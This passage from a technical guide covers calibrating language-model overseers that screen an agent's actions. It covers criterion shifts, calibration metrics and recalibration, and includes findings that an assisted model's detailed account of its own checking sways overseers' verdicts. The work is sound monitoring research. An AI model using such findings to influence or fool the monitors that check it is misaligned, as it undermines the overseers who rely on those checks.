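The material shown next to an item can shift the criterion a lot. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a faulty one that broke a single requirement, and the customer reviews shown always included one that exposed the fault. The 4,551 judgments varied only in how thorough an account of the assistant's checking came with the recommendation and whether each review named the restaurant it described.

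Detailed accounts made the overseers reject more good work. When the reviews carried no names, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while sensitivity d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The most susceptible model, Qwen3-next-80b, wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with an account that also included an assurance about the requirement in question. The same change raised the rate by only 8 and 11 percentage points for two Claude Opus models.

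Naming the restaurant on each review cut the odds of a false reject by about two thirds. Without the names, about 60% of the false rejects came with the explanation that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. That explanation disappeared when the names were added. In the three models not from Anthropic, false rejects still became more common as the account became more detailed.

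The evidence that discrimination held steady is weaker than the d′ values suggest. The overseers missed none of the roughly 285 faulty recommendations that came with a detailed account, so the d′ of 2.66 depends largely on the correction for perfect rates. If the true hit rate were 99%, d′ would be about 2.1. The data rule out a collapse in discrimination but not a modest fall.

Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are faulty, the detailed account is worth having only if a missed fault is at least about 15 times as bad as a false reject. The running case's ratio is 20, so by this measure the detailed account would be justified. But if only 1% of the recommendations were faulty, the same error rates would raise the required ratio to about 1,500.

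The order of the answer options also affects c. Laubrock asked six small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Swapping the order of "human" and "AI" in the question moved c by 0.78 on average. Telling the model that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved c by 1.19 on average. Where c moved, it always moved towards answering "AI".

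The size of that second shift was usually wrong. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The raw models shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount, and five of the six assistants shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount. Naming the human share first in the sentence nearly halved the shift in one assistant. A developer who writes "about 1% of these actions are violations" into an overseer's prompt will probably move its criterion, but can't know in advance how far.

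Dong and colleagues looked for a model's default criterion. Each of their 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. For example, a humidifier suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule computes how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal, so the evidence is on the same scale for all 44 models tested. The criterion was clear enough to locate for 21 models that answered without a reasoning step, and 18 of these answered Yes less often than the rule warrants. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, erred in opposite directions.

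Some of this reluctance was a bias toward answering No. When the question became "is using the tool a mistake?", four of 16 models still mostly answered No, although No now meant going ahead. Asking an overseer both "is this a violation?" and "is this acceptable?" about the same labelled actions is an easy test for the same bias. An overseer biased toward No will look lenient under the first wording and strict under the second.

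Jev, which returns probabilities instead of words, had no such preference, and its probabilities for a statement and its reverse added up to 1.01 on average. It was still reluctant when Dong and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5. Jev's c also depended on the available options. On the tool-calling benchmark, it was −1.15 when Jev judged a single statement and +0.02 when Jev could choose between calling the tool, asking the user and declining.

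A model's criterion on the physical questions did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks, and the correlation with the tool-calling benchmark was −0.01. A developer therefore has to measure the criterion, c, on the kind of item the overseer will judge, with the prompt the overseer will use.

Cacioli preregistered the prediction that sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is, would control the criterion. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The task was to separate right answers from wrong ones using the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

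Temperature is a poor way to adjust strictness. It moved the criterion from about −2.9 to −1.4 in the widest case, but it also raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, so the higher AUROC doesn't mean the models knew more. A higher temperature changes the answers as well as the model's confidence in them, so the correct and incorrect answers to be separated were no longer the same. An overseer that judges a fixed action avoids part of this problem, but if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, that reasoning would still vary with temperature.

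### How well the theory fits

If signal detection theory describes these models, changes meant to bias the answer should move c but not d′. Laubrock found this approximately true. Changing the stated share of AI texts moved d′ by 0.14 on average, and changing the option order moved it by 0.16. Both changes moved c far more, and neither moved d′ in a consistent direction. But the change in d′ was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. Many of the 72 are uninformative about c because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt. c moved reliably in all 14 comparisons without this problem, and d′ in three of them.

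An experiment by Dong and colleagues provides stronger support. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had nudged towards Yes. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they scored, and AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its old value wherever they could measure it. The criterion can evidently change with almost no effect on discrimination.

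The assumption that evidence varies on a smooth scale fits less well. In the physical questions, the typical model answered Yes 13% of the time when a tool made things slightly worse and 40% of the time when it left them no better. The rate then stayed between 43% and 52% however much the tool helped. These models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its strength. An overseer that did the same would give similar scores to trivial and flagrant breaches.

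A negative d′ is the clearest sign that the criterion is not the problem. Qwen3-8B, one of the assistants Laubrock tested, judged newspaper texts with a d′ of −1.01, meaning it tended to find human texts more AI-like than AI texts. Moving the criterion can't reverse that order. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same texts with a median d′ of 2.66, so the models contained the information but used it the wrong way round in their answers.

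I would treat d′ and c as a good first diagnosis and not as constants of an overseer.

 A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts means little.

### State the costs in the prompt, or apply the threshold in code

A developer who has set a cost ratio can write it into the prompt and let the overseer decide, or ask it only for a probability and compare that with the threshold in software. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested the first approach on six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They turned 200 cases from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as one of a student who had failed every course and might drop out. They first asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same case with the costs of both errors and asked for a probability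 and a decision.

This design separates two mistakes that can look the same in the final decision. The model can change its probability because the stakes have changed, even though the evidence has not, or it can report a probability and then choose an action that doesn't follow from it. In the student's case, needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should intervene whenever the probability of dropout is at least 0.091.

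The models made both mistakes often. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Mentioning the costs also moved the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between samples. The threshold in the running case is only 0.048, so a shift of that size could easily move a probability across it.

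Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models, but it didn't reliably stop the probabilities from moving. Training the models on correct decisions helped with both problems, but models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs appeared in a form unlike any in training.

Supplying the probability as well doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models the probability that an answer was correct and a probability threshold for giving it. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that two of the model families actually followed rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in another family it fell. Some models were also influenced by their own assessment of the answer, so a failure to compare two numbers doesn't explain the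 whole discrepancy.

Larger models probably do better. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent. A developer who wants to rely on stated costs can use a test from *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage. The developer states several cost ratios in turn and checks whether the model's decisions move along its ROC curve to the points those ratios imply.

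For most overseers, though, it is better to apply the threshold in code. The decision then always matches the score, and changing the cost ratio doesn't require rerunning the overseer. The prompt should leave out the costs in that case, since mentioning them can distort the probability.

The main argument for stating costs is that they may depend on details only the overseer has read, such as whether a database is a test copy or the live one. The overseer can instead report the probability of a violation in one call and the kind of system at risk in another, and the software can look up the ratio for that kind of system. The software also detects missing ratios, whereas the small models, when asked directly, correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

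### What each diagnosis calls for

If d′ is adequate but c is wrong, the overseer needs a new threshold or a different prompt. If the overseer gives scores, moving the threshold is enough, and a small labelled sample can show which way to move it. Dong and colleagues tested five models on five benchmarks. When they pushed the models towards acting without first looking at labels, balanced accuracy got worse in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they instead used 50 labelled examples to choose a constant to add to the log-odds of the answer, which is equivalent to moving the threshold, they improved five of 20 combinations and harmed none. They were aiming for a c of 0, but an overseer in the running case should aim for about 0.80.

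An overseer that returns only verdicts has no threshold to move, so the developer has to change the overseer's input. Labelling each piece of evidence with what it is about takes little work, and removing the other model's description of how diligent it was may also help. Telling the overseer to be stricter or more lenient is less reliable. Cacioli tried system prompts of both kinds and got no graded shift in the criterion, c. The cautious prompt moved c by at most 0.11, lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the two assistant models refuse 8% and 11% of the questions.

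An overseer with low d′ needs better evidence or a better model. Overseer J would lose 1,883 in the running case even with the best possible threshold, barely less than having no overseer, so tuning its threshold is mostly a waste of time. Showing it the files an action would touch, the user's original request, or worked examples might help more. On Laubrock's chat messages, putting 16 labelled texts in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests, while two examples hardly helped.

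Extra reasoning is a less certain remedy. On Dong and colleagues' physical questions, it improved discrimination only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and it mainly moved the criterion in several larger ones. Training on labelled answers raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points but did not reliably raise it on other benchmarks. The labels should therefore come from the kind of action the overseer will judge.

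If d′ is negative, reversing every verdict is risky because it could correct the verdicts on one kind of item but make them worse on another. A classifier that Laubrock trained on the internal activations for newspaper texts had the wrong sign on chat messages.

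## Test how far the stated probabilities can be trusted

The threshold of 0.048 is best for the running case only if about 4.8% of the actions scored 0.048 are violations. A good d′ doesn't guarantee this, so a developer has to compare the scores with labels.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

The usual method is to sort labelled actions into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its actions that are violations. The table shows this comparison for an invented sample of 1,000 actions.

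| Score range | Actions | Mean score | Violations | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.04 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.95 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the mean score, with one point per bin. The points of a well-calibrated overseer lie on the diagonal. Here the low scores are too low and the high scores are too high, so the points start above the diagonal and end below it, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence.

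The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (actions in bin / all actions) × |observed share − mean score|

For this sample it is (500 × 0.06 + 200 × 0.02 + 100 × 0 + 80 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.15) / 1,000, or 0.056.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable action, so lower is better. If every action in the sample had exactly its bin's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.156. It breaks down as follows:

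Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here 0.005. Resolution measures how far the bins' observed shares spread around the overall share of 31.2%, here 0.064. Uncertainty is 0.312 × 0.688, or 0.215, and is the same for every overseer tested on this sample. So most of this overseer's Brier score comes from violations it can't distinguish from other cases, and very little comes from miscalibration.

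An overseer that gave every action a score of 0.312 would have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.215. For this reason, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration measures should not be used to choose between systems. They prefer proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. They would use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether a system needs recalibrating.

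That seems right for choosing an overseer, but a proper scoring rule can still be uninformative about one particular threshold. The Brier score is equivalent to an average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equally weighted, so thresholds below 0.1 get only a tenth of the weight. The score also looks good when violations are rare. In the running case, an overseer that always reported 0 would have a Brier score of 0.01 and catch nothing. Dividing that score by 0.0099, the Brier score of an overseer that always reports the base rate, reveals the problem because the result is slightly above 1. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the log score, another proper rule, that averages loss only over a plausible range of base rates at a fixed cost ratio.

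### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can change ECE a lot. If all 1,000 actions in the sample went into one bin, the mean score would be 0.300 and the observed share 0.312, for an ECE of 0.012. The low scores are too low and the high scores too high, so the errors nearly cancel when averaged together. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that even with 15 bins, a common choice, ECE underestimated the error for some models.

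Using many bins creates the opposite problem. Suppose a bin holds 20 actions with a true violation rate of 30%. By chance alone, the observed rate will differ from 30% by an average of 8 percentage points, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can overestimate the true error, and that the least biased number of bins depends on the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of items were generally less biased than bins of equal width. Equal-width bins work particularly poorly when violations are rare. In the running case, a bin from 0 to 0.1 would hold 98% of all actions, including some on each side of the threshold.

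A simulation can show how much of an expected calibration error (ECE) could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues gave each item an artificial label, drawn at random with the probability Jev had stated, then recalculated ECE, and repeated this 1,000 times. Jev's probabilities are perfectly calibrated for these labels by construction, yet the typical ECE on one of their benchmarks was 0.074.

A full reliability curve needs many labels. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. With a base rate of 1%, a developer would have to label about 20,000 random actions to find 200 violations. Labeling only actions with scores close to the threshold takes fewer labels. Selecting actions by score doesn't change the share of violations at each score, whereas deliberately adding violations does. In the running case,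 500 labels for actions with scores near 0.048 would be enough to estimate the share of violations there to within about two percentage points.

### Faults that move the threshold

With fewer labels, a developer can fit a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of a violation = α + β × log-odds of the stated score

A well-calibrated overseer has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If the intercept is negative, the scores are too high overall, and if it is positive, they are too low.

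Suppose the overseer in the running case states log-odds at twice their true size, which gives a slope of 0.5. The branch deletion, with a true probability of 0.12, then gets a score of 0.018. This is below the threshold of 0.048, so the software runs it. The threshold corresponds to stated odds of 1/20. Doubling log-odds squares the odds, so the true odds at the threshold are 1/√20, or about 1 to 4.5. The software therefore rejects only actions with a true probability above about 0.18. It catches 29 violations instead of 58, and the loss rises from 1,197 to about 1,470.

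This overconfidence in effect replaces the cost ratio of 20 with its square root, 4.5. Halving the log-odds squares the ratio, to 400. An intercept fault that doubles or halves all the odds does the same to the ratio. The table compares these faults when the developer keeps the threshold at 0.048. Its ECE values are exact and don't depend on bins.

| Fault in the scores | True probability at the threshold | Violations caught | False rejects | Loss | ECE |
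|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 58 | 356 | 1,197 | 0 |
| Log-odds doubled (too extreme) | 0.18 | 29 | 54 | 1,470 | 0.008 |
| Log-odds halved (too timid) | 0.0025 | 96 | 3,776 | 3,865 | 0.046 |
| Odds halved (too low) | 0.091 | 44 | 158 | 1,274 | 0.004 |
| Odds doubled (too high) | 0.024 | 71 | 724 | 1,308 | 0.008 |
| No score below 0.05 | none: rejects everything | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0.044 |

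Underconfident scores do far more damage here than overconfident ones. An action with a true probability of 1% gets a score of 0.09, so thousands of ordinary actions end up above the threshold. The developer would do better with no overseer, which would result in a loss of 2,000.

Overconfidence causes false rejects when the threshold is above 0.5. The threshold can be that high when a false reject is the worse error, or when a developer calibrated the overseer's scores on a benchmark in which half the items were violations. In the running case, the threshold for scores calibrated this way is 0.83. If the overseer doubles the log-odds of those scores, an action that should have scored 0.69 reaches 0.83. The software then catches 73 violations but wrongly rejects about 800 actions instead of 356, and the loss is about 1,348. Doubling the log-odds changes no labels at a threshold of exactly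 0.5, so a developer who tested the overseer only at that default would not notice the fault.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for intervention, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110. Another model, for coronary artery disease, was developed at 18 European and American centres and had two faults when researchers tested it in Innsbruck. Its estimates were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63.

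The straight-line fit can miss a fault confined to one end of the scale, because the curve can stray from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1. This is serious when the threshold is low, as the last row of the table shows. That overseer is well calibrated except that its scores never fall below 0.05. It could pass any test on high-risk actions, but every score it gives is above a threshold of 0.048, so the software rejects every action.

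Scores can also be right on average but wrong within groups. Suppose 1,000 actions score 0.05 and 50 of them are violations, which matches the score. If 500 are database commands with 45 violations and the other 500 are file edits with 5, the true risks are 9% and 1%. If rejecting a harmless action loses 1 and accepting a violation loses 20, rejecting all 1,000 actions loses 950, accepting them all loses 1,000, and rejecting only the database commands loses 555. No single threshold on the score can separate the two groups, because all the actions have the same score.

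Flores and colleagues found that predictions of hospital deaths ranked patients more accurately among African Americans than among Caucasians, but were badly miscalibrated for the first group and almost perfectly calibrated for the second. The public dataset had too few African American patients to generalise from. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures miscalibration within groups for language-model judges, without dividing the scores into bins. It sorts the items in a group by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus score, and takes the range of that total. It then divides the range by the variation that chance would produce in a group of that size, and reports the worst group.

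### When a good average misleads

In the table of faults, the overseer that doubles log-odds and the one that doubles odds both have an ECE of 0.008, which most developers would consider excellent, but the first misses 71 violations and the second misses 29. ECE averages over all actions, most of which are harmless and have tiny scores and tiny calibration gaps. It also ignores whether the scores are too high or too low.

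Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give an identity that picks out the gaps that matter for accepted items:

false omission rate = mean score of accepted items + mean calibration gap of accepted items

The calibration gap of an item is the true frequency of violations at its score minus the score itself. The false omission rate is the average of those true frequencies over the accepted items, so it equals their average score plus their average gap. If the scores are calibrated, the gap is zero and the false omission rate can't exceed the threshold. If the scores are too low, the false omission rate exceeds their average by the full shortfall. In the running case with doubled log-odds, the scores of the 9,917 accepted actions add up to about 4 expected violations, but 71 of those actions are violations.

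Setting the threshold equal to the largest acceptable false omission rate would be safe if the scores were reliable. Messoudi and Mansar tested this rule on six datasets with several typed decision models and other scorers, at limits from 5% to 50%. In 42% of the 250 settings where the software accepted anything, the false omission rate on test data exceeded the limit, once by 73 percentage points. At a limit of 15%, Jev's rate was 3.3% on a dataset of harmful prompts, so the rule was stricter than necessary, but 22.8% on a task of discarding irrelevant scientific documents, which exceeded the limit. Jev's ECE was 0.034 on the first and 0.29 on the second.

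The same experiments include a case where the much worse model had the lower ECE. Kev is a small open model with an interface like Jev's. On the task of discarding documents irrelevant to a programming question, the released version had an ECE of 0.051 and a version fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples had an ECE of 0.16. But the released version's AUROC was only 0.599, not far above chance, and the fine-tuned version's was 0.81. The Brier scores ranked them correctly, at 0.245 for the released version and 0.205 for the fine-tuned one. About half of the documents were relevant, so always answering 0.5 would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The released version was well calibrated mainly because it rarely gave confident scores, and none of its test scores fell below 0.15.

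### What language-model judges get wrong

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The paper measured confidence by asking for a number from 0 to 100, by asking the question ten times and counting votes, and, for eight of the models, by using token probabilities.

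When models stated their confidence, ECE ranged from 0.12 for the most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, about the same as a coin flip, and had an ECE of 0.39. If nearly all of a model's calibration error was overconfidence, its accuracy plus its ECE approximates its average confidence. For 11 of the 14 models, that sum is between 86% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%, so their confidence seems to have depended very little on whether they could do the task.

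Counting votes didn't reliably improve calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain by this method. Counting votes lowered the ECE of DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 0.12 to 0.07 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.18 to 0.35.

The size of these errors should be treated with caution. Five models were right less than 49.7% of the time under at least one method, and Mistral-Nemo was right only about 20% of the time under all three, which is hard to explain when there are only two answers to choose from. One explanation could be that unusable answers were counted as wrong. If so, formatting problems would account for part of the measured overconfidence. JudgeBench is also deliberately difficult, and none of the models is newer than mid-2025. Still, the direction of the error matters for a low threshold. A judge that is 95% confident an action is acceptable gives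 it a violation score of 0.05. If such verdicts are right only 80% of the time, the true risk is 0.20, four times the score.

Typed decision models aren't always overconfident, although *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes overconfidence as a known trait of LLM judges. Guo and colleagues measured Jev's calibration on the 31 alignment-failure benchmarks where they could ask it a plain yes-or-no question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047 when they pooled all the items. When they calculated ECE separately for each benchmark, the median was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 expected from chance, and on 24 of the 31 benchmarks the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

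The pooled figure is low because Jev's scores were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Most of the excess error came from scores that didn't match each benchmark's base rate. Error also varied greatly by type of failure. ECE was 0.040 for jailbreaks but 0.546 for social bias, where the question described something different from what the labels recorded. An overseer usually works on one kind of stream, so the figure for a single benchmark is a better guide than the pooled figure to what a developer will see.

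Jev's stated probabilities also erred in different directions depending on the question format. They were too moderate for yes-or-no answers, with a median within-benchmark slope of 1.58, and too extreme when Jev chose between yes, no and undetermined, with a median slope of 0.65. Ignoring the intercepts, a threshold of 0.048 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.009 with the first format and 0.12 with the second. A developer who switched from the first format to the second without changing the threshold would go from rejecting far too much to accepting too much.

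Guo and colleagues found a second case where a lower ECE did not mean better ranking. On 1,360 human-labelled responses to harmful requests, the benchmark's own language-model scorer had a lower ECE than Jev (0.045 against 0.062) but ranked the responses less well (an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.971). The benchmark scorer's slope was 0.34, so its scores near 0 and 1 were much too extreme. The two had nearly equal Brier scores.

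### What ten labels can fix

If Jev ranks failures well but its scores are miscalibrated, moving the threshold should recover much of the lost performance. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing a threshold on 10 randomly selected labelled items from each benchmark and measuring F1 on the rest. The median F1 rose from 0.706 at the default threshold of 0.5 to 0.793, and using 50 labelled items instead of 10 hardly improved it further. The best possible threshold, chosen with knowledge of every label, would have reached 0.849.

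The gain was very uneven, however. Most of it came from four benchmarks with rule-based labels, where Jev ranked the items very well but rarely gave a failure a score above 0.5. Eight benchmarks had validated labels, meaning labels that follow from a known correct answer or that researchers had checked against human judgments. On those eight, the threshold chosen on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025, so the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels give no reason to prefer it to the default of 0.5. Even when Guo and colleagues chose the threshold on half of a benchmark's items, it did worse than 0.5 on six benchmarks and no better than flagging everything on four others.

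These results also use F1, which is a poor guide to cost. Ten labels are useful only where failures are common, as they were on most of these benchmarks. In the running case, ten random actions would contain no violation about 90% of the time.

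## Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold

A developer can correct for an overseer's miscalibrated scores in two ways. One is to recalibrate them by fitting a function on labelled cases that maps each score to the frequency of violations at that score, then apply the cost threshold as before. The other is to keep the scores and move the threshold. Doing neither can lead to many false alarms. *TypedBench* applied a threshold of 4.8%, which is right for calibrated scores at a cost ratio of 20 to 1, to Jev's raw scores on 500 synthetic emails, about half of them phishing. Jev was underconfident, so nearly all the legitimate emails scored above the threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of the 500.

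### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, or logistic scaling, uses the same straight line that served as a test of calibration in the previous section. For a stated score s:

recalibrated log-odds = α + β × ln(s / (1 − s))

recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−recalibrated log-odds))

An ordinary logistic regression on the labelled sample finds α and β by minimising the average log loss. The log loss of a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the recalibrated score gives to the true label. In the overconfident version of the running case, where the stated log-odds are twice their true size, the fit would give an α of about 0 and a β of about 0.5. The branch deletion's score would go from 0.018 back to 0.12.

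John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. The straight line is exactly right if the input is normally distributed with the same spread for violations and acceptable items, as in the running case. When the spreads differ, as they did in Cacioli's language models, the true relation is a curve. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, describe two extensions with a third parameter. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to the line, which allows for unequal spreads but can give a higher raw score a lower recalibrated one. Beta calibration multiplies ln(s) and ln(1 − s) by different constants, so it can stretch low scores more than high ones.

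Some software, including the widely used scikit-learn library, applies the line to s instead of its log-odds. This is a poor choice when the threshold is low. In the overconfident running case, stated scores of 0.0025 and 0.018 correspond to true risks of 4.8% and 12%. A line on the raw scores that matched both would be so steep that it would map a stated score of 0.10 to 96%, when the true risk is 25%.

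Fitting two parameters doesn't take many labels, but the labeled sample must include some violations. A random sample of 2,000 actions from the running case would contain about 20 violations. If the straight line is the right shape, that would usually put the recalibrated odds near the threshold within a factor of about 1.6 of the true odds. Even a factor-of-two error in the odds raises the loss by only 6% to 9%, so 20 violations would be enough here.

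Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, also set their minimum at 20 positive labels. They used Jev to answer yes-or-no questions about Texas police reports of road crashes, such as whether a driver was tired, and collected 2,416 usable human labels. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, while the true rate was 2.7%. Eleven of the 16 questions had enough positive labels for a separate Platt fit. On held-out reports, the fits reduced the ECE for ten of the eleven, and the median ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.003.

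### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling fixes α at 0 and fits only the slope, as 1/T:

recalibrated log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s)) / T

Underconfident scores need a temperature T below 1, while the overconfident scores in the running example need a T of 2. Temperature scaling became popular after a 2017 study of neural networks, and it needs the fewest labels because it has only one parameter to fit. Tang and Zheng cite a comparison in which applying a single temperature made some cheap language models better calibrated than Jev.

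The method assumes that the scores are only too extreme or too moderate, and that a score of 0.5 correctly indicates a 50% probability. It can lower scores that are under 0.5 only by raising those that are over 0.5, so it can't correct an overseer whose scores are all too high. Jev's answers about crash reports had this fault, with an α of −0.82 as well as a slope of 1.63. An overseer of rare violations seems likely to have it too, since a model without information about the base rate is unlikely to give scores near 1%.

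Small samples can also make the fit fail. If every labelled case is on the correct side of 0.5, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the recalibrated scores all end up near 0 or 1. Platt scaling has the same problem whenever some cut-off separates the labelled violations from the acceptable items almost perfectly. This happened for 10 of the 16 crash questions, so Rafe and Das reported no slope for Jev's raw scores on them. Scores near 0 or 1 may still give good labels at one threshold, but they give little information about the cases in between.

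### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed it for recalibration in 2002. The algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score and starts with each case as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher share of violations than the block above it, the algorithm merges the two and calculates their combined share. It stops when the shares never fall as the score rises.

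| Stated score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation? | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Recalibrated score | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it is more prone to overfitting. The table shows both. A single violation at 0.03 determines where the software would start rejecting, and a single violation at 0.70 produces a recalibrated score of 1. Unlike a line, the fit at one score doesn't use data from distant scores, so it would need several hundred labels near a threshold of 0.048 to be accurate there, and thousands to be accurate everywhere.

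### How the methods compare

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a model with a dataset. They ranked the methods by how much each lowered the Brier score. A function applied to the scores afterwards can't add information about which items are violations, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. ECE is less suitable because methods that sort scores into bins do well on it, even when they damage the ranking.

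For yes-or-no problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration did best on average, and isotonic regression did worse than smooth curves. But the gains were small where the models were already good. In the largest collection, which had 832 experiments, the best method beat about 60% of its rivals, while leaving the scores unchanged beat about 50%.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found weaker support for Platt scaling. Across 21 classifiers, Platt scaling improved log loss only about half the time, compared with 67% for beta calibration. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse on average. The comparison is a little unfair to every method, because the recalibrated models had less training data than the originals. Both studies used models that classify tables or images, so they are only indirect evidence about overseers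 that read text.

The crash reports give more direct evidence. Rafe and Das fitted each method on half the reports and tested it on the other half, pooling all the questions. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069 and gave the same Brier score. But the calibration slope afterwards was 0.97 with Platt scaling and 0.77 with isotonic regression, so isotonic regression had turned overly moderate scores into overly extreme ones.

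Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible default for an overseer. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that versions with one, two and three parameters performed about equally well when labels were scarce, and that the three-parameter version outperformed the others as labels increased. The developer should check any recalibration on labels not used in the fit, and keep the raw scores if they do better. Rafe and Das kept all the answers about each report in the same half of the data so that they didn't test on reports already used in the fit. Actions from one agent session should be kept together for the same reason.

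### Why both routes give the same labels

Let g be a strictly increasing recalibration function, t the cost threshold, and r the raw score that g turns into t. Because g preserves order, an action's recalibrated score g(s) is at least t exactly when its raw score s is at least r. Rejecting when g(s) ≥ t is therefore the same rule as rejecting when s ≥ r.

For Platt scaling with a positive β, the matching raw threshold is:

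log-odds of r = (log-odds of t − α) / β

In the overconfident running case, t is 1/21, or about 0.048, which corresponds to odds of 1/20. Dividing the log-odds by 0.5 squares the odds to 1/400, so r is 1/401, or about 0.0025. A developer can recalibrate the scores and use a threshold of 0.048, or keep the raw scores and use 0.0025. Either choice brings the loss back down from about 1,470 to 1,197. Doing both would be a mistake, because a threshold of 0.0025 on recalibrated scores would reject about 3,800 acceptable actions.

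Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, since it gives whole ranges of raw scores the same value. Applying a threshold t to the recalibrated scores still produces the same labels as setting the raw threshold at the lowest raw score whose recalibrated value reaches t. But a raw threshold that splits one of these ranges has no recalibrated equivalent, because the actions in that range now have the same score.

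### When each route is better

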